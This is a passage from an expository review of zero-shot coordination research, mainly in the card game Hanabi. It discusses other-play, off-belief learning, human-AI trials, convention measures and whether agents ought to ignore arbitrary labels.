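These averages include points from games in which the team lost its last life. Under strict scoring, those games would have scored zero: nine of the 20 with the other-play agent and 17 of the 20 with the self-play agent. The averages could then have been no higher than 13.75 and 3.75, respectively.

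Tests that paired programs with each other had shown little sign of this difference. The self-play agent averaged 20.99 points with agents from other runs of the same code, about a point less than other-play agents with the auxiliary task averaged with one another. Agents trained the same way can share habits that work among themselves but make no sense to a person.

The trial supports the idea that an agent's private codes harm its play with people. But it tested only one agent of each kind, and their training differed in more than whether colours were shuffled. It also couldn't measure how much ignoring a label that people share would hurt play, because neither agent had learned from people which labels they use.

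### Score and preference

In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) compared an other-play agent with SmartBot, a program with handwritten rules that include common human conventions. The 29 participants, 19 of whom rated themselves as experienced players, played three games with each agent without knowing which was which.

Scores with SmartBot and the other-play agent did not differ significantly, but participants clearly preferred SmartBot. They trusted it more, found it easier to understand and considered it the better player. One participant scored 70 points over three games with the other-play agent and 35 with SmartBot, yet expressed the strongest possible preference for SmartBot.

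Experienced players accounted for much of the difference. Novices rated the two agents about equally, but experts rated the other-play agent much lower for teamwork and for understanding their intentions. One participant complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away", after the agent had failed to act on several hints.

The study found no significant difference in scores between the agents, but with 29 people it could have missed a moderate one. Scores also rose between the first three games and the last three, which suggests that people were learning to work with their partners, so the averages measure more than success at a first meeting. The comparison is also an indirect test of labels, because a handwritten program and a trained network differ in almost everything they do.

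Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025) ran a larger trial, reported in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*. Each of the 241 participants played four games with each of two agents, drawn from a set of eight that included an other-play agent, off-belief agents of levels 1, 2 and 4, and SmartBot. The first game with each agent was for practice. Many participants were new to Hanabi, and only 93 rated their familiarity with it at 4 or more out of 7.

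People scored higher with the off-belief agents than with the other-play agent, and rated the off-belief agents among the best teammates. They rated the other-play agent and SmartBot similarly, unlike in 2021. The larger share of novices may explain this, since novices in the earlier trial also rated the two about equally.

The same agents ranked differently when playing with a varied pool of other programs. Other-play averaged 16.40 points with this pool, while the three off-belief agents averaged between 12.54 and 14.82. Several programs in the pool came from the same line of work as the other-play agent, which probably helped it. A varied set of artificial partners is therefore not a reliable substitute for people.

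People's scores with an agent also correlated only weakly with their ratings of it (0.20, excluding the agent that moves at random). Obvious mistakes seem to have mattered a great deal. Participants could press a button when their partner made a questionable move. Of the presses that came after the agent played a card, 43% concerned a card that the agent had enough information to recognise as unplayable. In games between programs, the other-play agent made such plays on about 1.2% of its turns, compared with 0.8% to 1.0% for the off-belief agents. The other-play agent's low rating may therefore partly reflect errors unrelated to labels.

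### Imitations of human players

Trials with people are slow and expensive, so researchers often replace the human partners with networks trained to imitate recorded human games. In 2021, Hu and colleagues trained one on two-player games from a general board-game site and paired it with their agents. The table gives average scores under strict scoring.

| Agent | Score with the imitation of human play |
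|---|---|
| Self-play (SAD) | 0.83 |
| Other-play | 8.55 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief, level 3 | 16.54 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 16.76 |

Level-1 agents, which use essentially no conventions, scored 5 points more than other-play agents. The conventions that other-play leaves in place seem to hurt its agents when they play with human-like partners, although they helped the agents play with one another.

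Agents also did better with some conventions than with none. Level 2, which assumes sensible play from its partner, added about 2.5 points, while levels 3 and 4 together added only 0.7. In three-player games, level 2 was the best level, with 14.09 points against 12.18 for other-play. Copies of the imitation, which share the same habits, scored 17.46 with one another, more than 3 points above even the best off-belief agents.

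An agent could learn those habits from human games. Siu and colleagues (2025) note that some of the best reported scores with people came from piKL3, a method that uses human data to keep an agent's play close to human play as it learns. They couldn't include it in their trial because its developers had not released it.

In 2025, Dizdarević and colleagues created the Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge, which uses imitations of human players as test partners. In *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, Fukushima and Puphal (2026) report that these partners first learned to copy 147,621 games that remain private, then improved through a form of self-play that kept them close to human play. Developers can use a separate public set that includes 1,858 two-player games.

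Partners that imitate people make tests easy to run and repeat, but they may not react as people do. A person who loses trust in a partner may put in less effort or change strategy. Siu and colleagues (2025) point out that imitations probably don't reproduce this reaction, because recorded games between people rarely contain the strange moves that agents make.

### Measuring what players infer from hints

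Fukushima and colleagues developed a more direct measure than the score, called the convention gap, because you can't tell from a low score with people which conventions caused the trouble. Whenever somebody plays a card, the program considers every hand that fits the hints and visible cards, and calculates the probability that the play fails. The convention gap is the average of these probabilities minus the actual failure rate.

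Suppose a player knows only that one of her cards is red. The red 1 is on the table, and she can see no other red cards. Two 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5 are still unaccounted for, and only a 2 is playable, so playing the card should fail 7/9 of the time, or about 78%. If her partner hints red only when the card is playable, playing it will never fail.

The human figures below come from the 425 online Hanab Live games mentioned earlier. The off-belief figures come from 1,000 games per level between copies of the same agent.

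| Players | Predicted failure rate | Actual failure rate | Convention gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 31.4% | 5.3% | 26.16 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 7.8% | 6.3% | 1.57 |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 15.4% | 3.0% | 12.40 |
| Off-belief, level 3 | 19.1% | 2.2% | 16.91 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 22.3% | 2.5% | 19.88 |
| Off-belief, level 5 | 24.1% | 2.4% | 21.68 |

Level-1 agents mostly play cards that the literal information shows to be safe. People and higher-level agents play cards that look much riskier, but those plays seldom fail.

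Fukushima and colleagues proved that the gap averages zero if the shuffle is fair, the players use only the record of the game, and the partner's choices reveal nothing beyond their literal content. If the first two conditions hold, a gap shows that the partner's choices depended on the hidden cards in some further way, but not that the players had agreed on a convention. In one simulation, a program that played whatever card its partner hinted had a gap of 15.5 points with a partner that favoured playable cards.

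The gap does not measure skill either. People have a larger gap than level-5 agents, but the human pairs average 18.52 points per game and the agents 24.16. A large gap also does not prove that a particular convention is worth many points. When Fukushima and Puphal stopped level-5 agents from playing a card immediately after a colour hint about it, the agents lost only 2 points per game, mainly because they played many of the same cards a turn later. The agents lost almost 6 points when they were forbidden to play any card they knew only by colour.

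People also look for intentions in hints from artificial partners. Fukushima and colleagues examined 2,040 recorded games between 228 people and three hand-coded agents. An agent called Outer gives informative hints without considering what the person will infer, while Intentional and Full choose hints that should lead the person to a particular move. People took similar risks with all three, playing cards with an average predicted failure rate of 38% to 41%. Their plays actually failed 34.4% of the time with Outer, 17.6% with Intentional and 14.4% with Full.

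Even an agent that draws no conclusions from its partner's hints must consider what its partner will conclude from the hints it gives. Level-1 off-belief agents are better placed than Outer because they choose hints that help a partner act. But a partner can still infer too much from those hints. When Fukushima and Puphal paired level-1 with level-5 agents, 13.3% of the level-5 agents' plays immediately after a colour hint failed, compared with about 1% when they played with other level-5 agents. The mixed pairs averaged 19.33 points, less than the 21.09 that level-1 agents scored with copies of themselves.

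### Hints that point to another card

To find out where people differ from off-belief agents, Fukushima and Puphal divided plays by what had happened before them. The first four rows of the table cover all plays. The last two include only plays that followed a hint about a different card, which are also counted in the first four.

| Situation | People: share of plays | People: gap | Level 5: share of plays | Level 5: gap |
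|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately after a colour hint about the card | 29.0% | 40.9 | 40.4% | 40.3 |
| Immediately after a rank hint about the card | 24.5% | 20.1 | 24.3% | 11.9 |
| Card hinted earlier | 41.1% | 16.8 | 33.7% | 6.4 |
| Card never hinted | 5.4% | 46.2 | 1.5% | 21 |
| After a colour hint about another card | 2.6% | 61.3 | 0.3% | 13.7 |
| After a rank hint about another card | 1.3% | 41.1 | 0.2% | 10.3 |

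Level-5 agents most often play a card right after a colour hint, and in that situation people and agents have almost the same gap. The gaps differ most after hints about another card. These plays are rare, but weighting each gap by its share of plays shows that they account for about 2.1 of the 4.5 points by which the human gap exceeds the level-5 gap. People also gain more from cards hinted earlier, but level-5 agents offset most of that by playing more cards right after a colour hint.

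Many of the human plays in the last two rows fit a convention that the site's players call a finesse. Suppose every stack needs a 2, and a player hints that one of her partner's cards is a 3. The 3 can't be played yet, so the partner concludes that another of his cards is a 2. He then plays the card in an agreed position in his hand, although no hint has pointed to it. In 193 cases, people played such an unhinted card right after a colour hint about another card. Based on the literal information alone, 69.6% of these plays would be expected to fail, but only 5.7% did.

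A finesse is the closest thing in these data to using a label. The rules make no position in the hand better than another, and the play succeeds because both partners know which position to use. The other-play agents of 2020 could also use positions, because their training shuffled only the colours. But a human partner would not know a private rule such as "any colour hint means play your fifth card".

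Off-belief agents seem unable to discover the finesse for a different reason. If level-1 agents don't hint one card to get another played, level-2 agents have no reason to interpret hints that way, and the same is true of each later level. Fukushima and Puphal suggest that such a hierarchy may be unable to express these hints. In the situations where people did not exceed every level, they were not significantly closer to level 5 than to level 2. This agrees with the earlier tests, in which most of the improvement in play with the agent that imitated human play came at level 2.

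People on Hanab Live can learn the finesse from their community, which publishes its conventions and teaches them to new players. The gap was still 22.1 points for pairs who appeared together only once and whose members each played at most two of the recorded games. Some of these pairs may have met in games outside the sample, but many were probably strangers who had learned the same conventions. Level-1 agents from separate training runs had a gap of only 1.22. Like the people, these agents can cooperate at a first meeting, but they do so without conventions.

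The teaching also limits what these games show about focal points. People can use a position in the hand well once they have learned which one matters, but the games don't show which position untaught players would find most natural, or whether two such players would choose the same one. A second set of games, the public one from the coordination challenge, gave a similar gap of 27.62 points and almost the same pattern across situations. But those games come from the same community, and the set leaves out games in which the players lost all their lives.

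Imitating agents may fail to learn the finesse from such games. Fukushima and Puphal trained a network on 1,700 games from the public set and had it play with a level-5 agent, because it scored zero in every game with a copy of itself. When it played its newest card right after a colour hint about that card, its gap was 59.9 points, close to the 56.8 of level-5 agents. After colour hints about another card, its gap was −5.7, compared with 61.3 for people. A network trained on a similar number of level-5 games reproduced most of the level-5 pattern, so the small dataset doesn't fully explain the failure.

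This result is hard to interpret because level-5 agents rarely use hints about one card to signal another, so a person who treated their hints as finesses would often fail too. The test can't distinguish an imitation that never learned the convention from one that applies it to a partner who doesn't use it. The challenge's own test partners also learned from almost 90 times as many games and may have kept more of the rare conventions. Until somebody measures whether they did, a high score with them is better evidence that an agent understands people's common hints than that it can follow a finesse.

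## Must an agent that can work with any partner ignore labels?

Agents can often help people in Hanabi without using a label, because the rules give both players so much other information. The case for ignoring labels also applies beyond Hanabi. If designers share no labels, none of them can know which of several symmetric options another designer's learning rule will choose, so agents that rely on such choices agree only by chance. Hu and colleagues concluded that the best learning rule is other-play, which looks for the policy that scores highest without relying on such agreement.

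Apart from the problem of ties, this argument works for designers in that position. But it shows only that agents shouldn't rely on labels when something better is available.

With ten identical levers, no lever is a better choice than the others. Two strangers who both follow the rule "pull lever 1" match every time if they share the same numbering, and one time in ten if their numberings are unrelated, which is as often as if they chose at random. So the rule can't hurt them and may help. Ignoring labels helps only when following one means giving up a more reliable option, such as the lever worth 0.9.

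### What changes when designers share labels

The argument fails if two designers know that their levers have the same numbers. If their agents both follow the rule "pull the lowest-numbered lever worth 1 point", they score 1 point instead of 0.9.

Designers may also be unsure whether their numbering agrees. Suppose that it agrees with probability s and is otherwise unrelated. If both use the lowest-number rule, they average

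s + (1 − s)/9

points, which exceeds 0.9 when s is above about 0.89. If the safe lever paid only 0.5, a probability of 0.44 would be enough. Ignoring labels is therefore the right policy for designers who doubt that they share labels and have a good alternative.

Agents trained independently can still share labels. If two firms train their agents separately on the same published simulator, the agents can't adapt to each other's habits during training, but action 3 is the same lever for both.

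Cross-play experiments also usually keep the same action numbers, because all the training runs use the same code. With ten identical levers, a program that always chose action 1 would get a perfect cross-play score without solving the problem the test is about. Treutlein and colleagues prevented this by applying random symmetries to their agents before pairing them.

Some recent agents use labels and still work well with partners from other runs. Chirra and colleagues had language models write policies for Overcooked V2, a cooking game in which sometimes only one player can see which dish to make. In one layout, a policy by GPT-6 Astra starts with a code that links each recipe to the position of a marker, and changes the code if the cook responds wrongly. The model's six policies for that layout averaged 155 points when paired with one another, compared with −3 for other-play agents. Language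 models have far more prior knowledge than agents trained from scratch, so labels may explain little of the difference.

### What "any partner" can mean

In the lever game with nine levers worth 1 point and one worth 0.9, no single choice is best with every partner. The table is for an agent that knows what kind of partner it has.

| Partner | Best choice | Expected points | Points from the 0.9 lever |
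|---|---|---|---|
| Other-play agent | The 0.9 lever | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Self-play agent that settled on a lever at random | Any 1-point lever | 0.11 | 0 |
| Agent with the same lever numbers and the lowest-number rule | The lowest-numbered 1-point lever | 1 | 0 |
| Person who notices a red 1-point lever and always pulls it | The red lever | 1 | 0 |
| Person who notices only that one lever pays less and always pulls it | The 0.9 lever | 0.9 | 0.9 |

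Real people fall somewhere between the last two rows, and the best reply depends on how many of them notice the paint.

If "any partner" means every possible partner, including one that always pulls whichever lever the agent pulls least, the agent can guarantee itself only about 0.099 points. It does this by pulling each 1-point lever 9.9% of the time and the 0.9-point lever 11% of the time. The guarantee requires treating the nine equal levers alike, so this agent must ignore labels, and it earns only about a ninth of what two other-play agents earn together.

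Zero-shot coordination has a narrower goal than working with any partner, since it covers only partners that were also built to work with agents they haven't met. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) considers only partners that come from the same training process.

A designer who expects a mixture of partners has to weigh them by how common they are. If a share z of partners pull the 0.9 lever and each of the others has settled at random on one of the nine 1-point levers, the 0.9 lever earns 0.9z on average and any other lever earns (1 − z)/9. The 0.9 lever is therefore better once z exceeds about 11%, even though most partners may then come from self-play, because those partners are hard to match with any lever. People who always pull red are much easier to match, so red is the better choice if an agent meets as many of them as it does other-play agents.

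### Hanabi scores with different partners

In Hanabi, too, the ranking of methods depends on the partner. *Any-Play* (Lucas and Allen, 2022) tested every pairing of 128 two-player agents, trained with nine methods, for 2,500 games each, almost 41 million in all. The last column of the table covers partners trained with three methods not designed for playing with strangers.

| Method | With the same method | With other methods | With methods not designed for strangers |
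|---|---|---|---|
| SAD with auxiliary task | 17.7 | 13.1 | 5.9 |
| SAD with auxiliary task and other-play | 22.1 | 13.1 | 5.6 |
| Off-belief learning, level 5 | 24.2 | 5.2 | 1.0 |
| SAD with auxiliary task and Any-Play | 20.4 | 14.2 | 7.4 |

Other-play helped agents of the same kind play together, but it did not help them play with other kinds. Off-belief agents scored highest with one another and by far the lowest with all other partners. Their policies agree because they all come from the same procedure, which does not help with partners that come from a different one.

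The mix of partners probably exaggerates this failure. SAD was part of the training for 98 of the 128 agents but not for the off-belief agents, which therefore lacked something most of the pool shared.

Any-Play, Lucas and Allen's own method, trains a learner alongside a partner that receives a random number at the start of each game. Both agents earn a bonus if the learner works out the number from the partner's play. The partner therefore develops a recognisable style for each number, and the learner gets used to all of them. This lowered the self-play score from 24.1 to 22.5 but gave the best results with partners trained by unfamiliar methods. Any-Play doesn't shuffle any labels.

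Results with partners that play like people also conflict. Chirra and colleagues paired level-4 off-belief agents with imitations of human players, and the agents averaged 19.70 points. With the Will-Hanabi bot, a program that follows conventions written down by human players, the same agents averaged 5.19. The bot scores 21.05 with a copy of itself, so the low score came from pairing it with these agents.

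Agents trained by Chirra and colleagues did well with both. The researchers first gave GPT-6 Astra a written description of the conventions and had it write policies as code. They then trained neural networks in self-play, with a penalty for departing from the code's moves. The agents averaged 24.14 points with one another, 21.75 with the imitations and 21.97 with the bot. They became compatible with more partners by learning a convention, whereas the off-belief agents were trained to avoid arbitrary ones. However, the conventions and the games the imitations were based on come from the same community of players, so these results aren't evidence that the agents could work with people who play differently.

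### Training with relabeled partners

An agent can also learn to find out which labels its partner uses. Hammond, Craggs and colleagues (2024), in *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork*, started with a fixed set of partners, each with its own habits. In every episode, the learner plays with a partner drawn from this set and relabeled by a random symmetry. If a Hanabi partner hints red to ask for a discard, the learner also plays with versions of it that hint blue, green, yellow or white instead.

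The program doesn't need to alter the partner. It relabels what the learner sees and does, which has the same effect. If π_A is the learner's policy, π_B the partner's and φ⁻¹ the symmetry that undoes φ, then

J(φ(π_A), π_B) = J(π_A, φ⁻¹(π_B)).

Other-play uses the same relabelings to prevent partners from forming a code while they are still learning. In Hammond and colleagues' method, the partner already has a fixed code, and the learner has to work out which version of it the partner uses.

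They first tested this on a two-round game with ten equal levers, in which players see each other's first choice before making their second. The learner trained with five partners, each of which always pulled its own lever, and then played with ten partners that covered all the levers.

| Training | Score with the training partners | Score with all ten partners |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.2 | 0.6 |
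| With relabeled partners | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The ordinary agent guesses among the five levers it knows, matches its partner one time in five, and then copies its partner in the second round, so it averages 0.2 + 1 = 1.2 points. In the test, its first guess matches one time in ten, and in the second round it matches only the half of the partners whose levers it has seen before, so it averages 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6. The agent trained with relabeled partners learns to copy any lever and averages 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 in both cases.

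This agent loses 0.1 points in training because it discards information about labels, so it can't learn that nobody pulls five of the levers. The loss could be much larger with people. If 92% of them pulled a red lever and stayed with it, an agent that knew this would average 1.92 points over the two rounds by starting with red. The agent trained with relabeled partners would still average 1.1, because it learns from its partner's first choice but can't predict it.

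In Hanabi, Hammond and colleagues trained agents with different numbers of SAD partners and tested them with the SAD agents they had left out.

| Number of training partners | Ordinary training | With relabeled partners |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.15 | 9.12 |
| 6 | 13.09 | 15.40 |
| 11 | 14.69 | 16.34 |

With partners trained by a simpler learning method, the gains were between 0.3 and 1.0 points. Hammond and colleagues also recoloured the test partners at random, so every recolouring of a habit was equally likely, as the method assumes. The test therefore could not show what an agent would lose with partners who share a preference for particular colours.

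The agents trained with relabeled partners scored better partly because they could read more colour codes and partly because they hinted colours much less often than the ordinary agents. They relied more on other hints, such as ranks. A colour hint could set off an unexpected response, so training meant to help the agents cope with labels had partly taught them to avoid labels.

This caution helps only with some partners. When agents trained with SAD partners played with other-play agents, relabeling raised their average score from 15.69 to 17.72, but it lowered their scores with off-belief agents. Hammond and colleagues suggest that off-belief agents depend on colour hints, since they have been told the colour of about 65% of the cards they play. A player who avoids colour hints because some partners misread them also withholds information that other partners need.

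Relabeling adds variety only along symmetries that the designer knows. A broader approach trains an agent to respond well to a varied population of partners. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) describes several ways to create such a population. Fictitious co-play, for example, saves copies of each partner at the start, middle and end of training so that the partners differ in skill. In all these methods, the agent prepares for the partners that its designer thought to include, which may not resemble the ones it will meet.

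### When designers don't see the same task

The argument for ignoring labels also assumes that the designers agree about everything except labels. Each knows the exact task, knows that the other knows it, and so on. In *Noisy Zero-Shot Coordination*, Anwar, Pandian and colleagues (2024) point out that designers who train agents in simulation can achieve this only by sharing the simulator's code or agreeing on its details. Designers who do either will usually have the same lever numbers too. The argument therefore describes an unusual case, in which two designers know they face exactly the same task but have no common name for anything in it.

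In Anwar and colleagues' version of the problem, each agent gets its own inaccurate description of the real task. The agents share only the probabilities of the possible tasks and of the errors in each agent's description. Anwar and colleagues turn this back into an ordinary coordination problem by treating the real task as a hidden part of the state. The new state is the pair (s, E), where s is the usual state and E is the real task. E stays the same throughout an episode, and each agent observes its own inaccurate description of E in addition to its usual observations. Designers can then use other-play or another existing method.

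Their simplest test has three levers. Each lever's payoff comes from a normal distribution with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, and each agent sees the payoffs with random errors added. If the agents choose the same lever, they earn its true payoff. Otherwise they lose 2 points.

If both agents see the payoffs without error, they can pull the lever with the highest payoff and average about 6.7 points. If the errors are so large that the payoffs they see are uninformative, they match one time in three and average ⅓ × 5 − ⅔ × 2 = 0.33 points. If one lever, chosen without regard to its payoff, is red, two agents that always pull it average 5 points, however large the errors are. Label-free methods rely on partners seeing a task's structure the same way, and when they don't, a shared label can be more reliable.

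Anwar and colleagues also used a 16-round version in which each agent sees what the other pulled in the previous round. Agents trained with other-play for one fixed level of error coordinated well with partners that had the same level. But when one agent had accurate information and the other did not, the pair did only as well as if both had been poorly informed. After training with many levels of error, an agent that saw the exact payoffs and one that saw them with large errors did about as well together as two accurate agents. This training made little difference in the single-round game, because the agents couldn't learn from each other.

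Both partners needed the broader training, since giving it to only one helped little. The designers still had to agree on the possible tasks and errors, though perhaps only roughly. In the 16-round game, agents coordinated almost as well when they were unsure of their partner's level of error or had trained as if all payoffs were equally likely.

### Can a name be a reason for choosing?

Harsanyi and Selten's theory, like much of game theory, requires that names make no difference to the solution of a game. The best argument for this requirement is that a theory of rational choice should base its advice on the game itself. Suppose two people face the same game, but one reads the rules in English and the other in Japanese. If a theory's advice depended on the wording, following it could lead them to do different things and fail to coordinate. A theory that uses only the game's structure avoids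 this problem. It also applies to games that nobody has named yet, without a list of what people in each culture find striking.

Sugden (1995), in *A Theory of Focal Points*, separates the structure of a game from the way players describe it. Each player has a private description that identifies the options by labels, and a random process determines which labels each player sees. Players choose decision rules, which pick a label for every description they might have, and Sugden judges these rules by a standard of collective rationality. The best argument for this view is that nobody can choose a lever without identifying it somehow. If two players would both do better by following the rule "pull the one that looks different", they have the same kind of reason to follow it as to look at the payoffs.

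In Sugden's framework, the random process may number the levers separately for each player, which makes ignoring the numbers right, or give both players the same numbers. Many real labels fall between these cases. Suppose that one of the nine 1-point levers is red but the players don't always notice the paint. Both follow the rule "pull the red lever if you notice it, and otherwise the 0.9 lever". If each player notices the paint with probability n and both notice it with probability c, they average

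c + 0.9(1 − 2n + c)

points. This is more than the safe 0.9 when c/n is above about 0.95, meaning that a player who notices the paint can be 95% sure that the other has noticed it too. Paint that each player notices nine times in ten, independently of the other, fails this test. Paint that shows up only one day in ten passes it if both players always see it on the same days.

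## Can agents keep only the differences that people notice?

An agent that ignores every label ignores both the red paint and the arbitrary lever numbers, although people can coordinate using the paint and may have no way to do so using the numbers. Designers could avoid this by running other-play with a shorter list of relabelings, so that training shuffles only the labels that people treat as interchangeable.

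### Shuffling only some of the labels

Suppose that ten levers all pay 1 point and one of them is red. If the designers list all 10! symmetries, no policy has an other-play score above 0.1. If they list only the 9! reshufflings that leave the red lever in place, a team whose players pull red with probability p scores

p² + (1 − p)²/9.

The score is lowest at p = 0.1, where the players choose among all ten levers at random and average 0.1 points. It is highest at p = 1, where they always pull red and earn 1 point. Other-play therefore selects the red lever, and agents from two designers who use the same shortened list will match every time.

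This follows from the definition of other-play, which Muglich and colleagues extended to any group of relabelings. The shortened list is a group because combining or reversing relabelings that leave red in place also leaves red in place.

The list only lets the agents tell red apart from the other levers, without marking it as preferable. They choose red because no other lever is alone in its class. Suppose instead that two levers are red, three are blue and five are grey, and that training shuffles the levers within each colour. Players who always pull a red lever match half the time, compared with a third of the time for blue and a fifth for grey. Other-play selects red again, this time because it is the rarest colour. This fits Schelling's claim that a focal point works much better if it is unique.

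With one red lever, one blue and eight grey, "always red" and "always blue" both score 1, so the designers face a tie. Aharon and colleagues analyse such cases mathematically. If symmetry leaves exactly one option in a class of its own, that option is the focal point. If several options are each in their own class, players can still agree as long as they rank the classes in the same order of salience, but agreement isn't guaranteed if they find different things salient.

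The designers must therefore agree on what counts as noticeable. If one designer preserves colour and the other preserves position, the first agent will always pull the red lever and the second might always pull the leftmost, so they match only if the red lever is also the leftmost.

A shortened list can also lead agents away from a safe option. Suppose nine levers are worth 1 point each, one of them red, and a tenth is worth 0.9. Other-play with red left in place selects red because, under its objective, the partner is certain to single out the same lever. Designers who doubt this could leave red in place in only a share c of the training episodes and, in the rest, shuffle it with the other 1-point levers for one of the players. Always pulling red then scores more on average than the 0.9-point lever only if c is above about 0.89, the same threshold as for designers who are unsure whether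 their lever numbers agree.

Shortening the list of relabelings could also let designers agree on the answer in advance. A designer who leaves lever 3 in place will get agents that pull lever 3, and the same mathematics applies to the red lever. Muglich and colleagues note that a designer could always choose relabelings that leave one favoured policy unchanged, and they rule this out because the choice would be tailored to a single task. To follow that rule, designers would have to justify preserving red with a general claim about people, such as that they see colours but not a program's internal numbering, and apply that claim to every task.

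Even a label that people notice can make coordination harder if it has many equally good uses. The red lever is easier to use because there is only one sensible thing to do with it. In the cooking game Overcooked V2, other-play usually swaps only two ingredients and leaves positions in the kitchen unchanged. In one layout, it averaged 47 points in cross-play when agents saw the kitchen on a fixed grid, and 116.8 when Benintendi and colleagues centred each agent's view on the agent itself. They attributed the gain to the changed view, because agents with the fixed grid had developed extra conventions tied to particular places.

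### Comparing actions with what the agent sees

Many natural conventions rest on a resemblance between two things. For example, someone who wants strawberries but doesn't speak the shopkeeper's language can wave a red hat to ask for them. In *Learning to Coordinate with Humans using Action Features*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2022) tried to build agents that find such conventions without being given a list of labels to preserve.

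Most networks treat actions as numbered outputs. Such a network may receive a red light as input, but it has no information that its third output pulls a red lever. Ma and colleagues described actions by the same features as observations, so that "red" means the same thing in both. They tested several networks on a game called hint-guess, in which two players each hold five cards that both can see. Each card has a number from 1 to 3 and a letter from A to C. The hinter knows which of the guesser's cards is the target and shows one of their own cards as a hint. Both players earn 1 point if the guesser picks a card with the target's number and letter.

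If the target is 2B and the hinter also holds a 2B, showing it is the obvious hint. Other hints take more thought. In a smaller version of the game, suppose the hinter holds 1B and 3C and the guesser holds 1B and 2A. If the hinter shows 3C, which shares no number or letter with either of the guesser's cards, the target must be 2A, because a hinter who meant 1B would have shown 1B.

The most successful network used attention, a method that compares every item in the input with every other item and learns which pairs matter. It took the visible cards together with one possible action and estimated that action's value:

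Q(Aₖ) = F(average of Attention(O₁, …, Oₙ, Aₖ)).

The O's are the cards, Aₖ is the card that the action would show or guess, and F is an ordinary network. The program repeats the calculation for each possible action. Ma and colleagues trained these networks with plain self-play and shuffled the order of the cards, so the agents could not use a card's position as a code.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play |
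|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.85 | 0.27 |
| Attention, observations only | 0.87 | 0.27 |
| Attention, observations and actions (all runs) | 0.76 | 0.37 |
| Runs that matched similar cards | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Runs that matched dissimilar cards | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Other-play | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 0.29 | 0.27 |

Random play scores 0.28. Off-belief learning does no better because a hint carries no penalty and the rules give it no meaning, so a level-1 guesser learns nothing from it. Ordinary networks developed private codes that failed with partners from other training runs.

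The runs in which agents compared actions with observations fell into two groups. The hinter showed the card most like the target in one group and the card least like it in the other. Agents scored well with partners from their own group and close to zero with partners from the other. The overall cross-play score of 0.37 is about what one would expect from an even split.

Shortening the list of relabelings would leave the same two conventions, "show the most similar card" and "show the least similar card", because shuffling the numbers and letters in the same way for both hands changes neither. The runs that learned the similar-card convention scored higher in self-play, so designers could find the natural convention by training several teams and keeping the one with the highest score.

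Ma and colleagues then tested the similar-card agents with people. Ten university students each gave hints in 15 games and later guessed from one another's hints, without learning the results. Pairs of students scored 0.75, and the agents scored 0.77 when they guessed from the students' hints. The agents picked the same card as the human guesser in 81% of games, compared with 41% for an ordinary network. The researchers trained the agents without human data, but they tested only the group of agents whose convention looked natural to people.

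The way the designers encoded the cards also affected which ones the agents treated as similar. In a second version, each player held three cards with numbers from 0 to 19 and no letters. When the input treated every number as an unrelated name, agents scored 0.81 in self-play and 0.36 in cross-play. When a different encoding made nearby numbers look alike, the runs again split into two groups, and agents scored over 0.9 with partners from their own group. One group sorted both hands in the same order and matched the cards by rank, while the other sorted one hand in reverse. Both conventions scored about equally well, so choosing the highest-scoring team would not reliably select the same-order convention. The students didn't play this version, and they might not have matched by rank. With the hands 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, for example, the agents used a 2 to signal a 3, although both players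 held a 2.

The same kind of network would also solve the game with ten equal levers if its description of each lever included the colour but not the number. The nine plain levers would then look identical, so the network would have to give them all the same value. If it broke ties at random, a team would earn 1 point by always pulling the red lever, but an average of 1/9 by choosing among the plain ones. The designer's choice of features therefore has the same effect as a shortened list of relabelings.

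Designers could rely partly on language to choose which differences an agent keeps. In *A Generalist Hanabi Agent*, Sudhakar, Nekoei and colleagues (2025) describe both the state of a Hanabi game and each possible move in words, such as "reveal blue 2". A language model turns each description into a list of numbers, and the agent estimates a move's value by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The language model was trained on human text before it saw Hanabi, so which descriptions it treats as similar at the start depends partly on how people use words. Trained only through self-play, these agents cooperated with agents from other training runs and with agents built on different algorithms. Those partners were all programs, so the tests don't show whether people would find the agents' conventions natural.

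### Choosing a convention with an instruction

A designer who already knows what people would find natural can describe it in a sentence. Hu and Sadigh (2023), in *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination*, used a language model to turn such a sentence into a preference between actions.

Their small test game is called Say-Select. Alice sees five numbered balls, some worth 1 point and the others worth −1. She says a number, and Bob, who can't see the values, picks up a ball or ends the game. Each ball he picks up goes back on the table with a value of −1. People would expect Bob to take the ball Alice names, and to end the game when she repeats a number, since that ball is now worth −1. But nothing in self-play favors this convention over one in which "3" means ball 5.

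Hu and Sadigh gave the language model the instruction "I should select the same number as my partner", told it what Alice had just said, and recorded the probability p that it assigned to each of Bob's actions. During training, Bob then chose the action with the highest value of

Q(a) + λ log p(a),

where Q is the expected reward and λ sets the strength of the preference. If two actions are equally good, the language model's preference decides. If one is much better, the reward decides. All ten training runs found the natural convention, including the rule for stopping, which the instruction doesn't mention and which the language model couldn't work out by itself.

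The result of other-play in this game also depends on whether training shuffles the words and balls together. Alice's words have no effect on the rules, so the task's symmetries include separate reshufflings of the five words and the five balls, 120 × 120 = 14,400 in all. Other-play with all of these symmetries breaks the link between the word "3" and ball 3. If training instead applies the same reshuffling to words and balls, only 120 symmetries remain, and agents can still use "take the ball she names" but not "take the next ball up". A designer could therefore rule out the odder codes without a language model by keeping each word matched to its ball.

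Hu and Sadigh wrote two instructions for an agent playing Hanabi. One was to play cards whose colour its partner had hinted, as experienced players often do, and the other was to play cards whose rank its partner had hinted. For each combination of a partner's last move and a possible reply, they asked GPT-3.5 whether the instruction recommended that reply. The answers gave the agent only rough guidance, and it learned the rest of the game from rewards.

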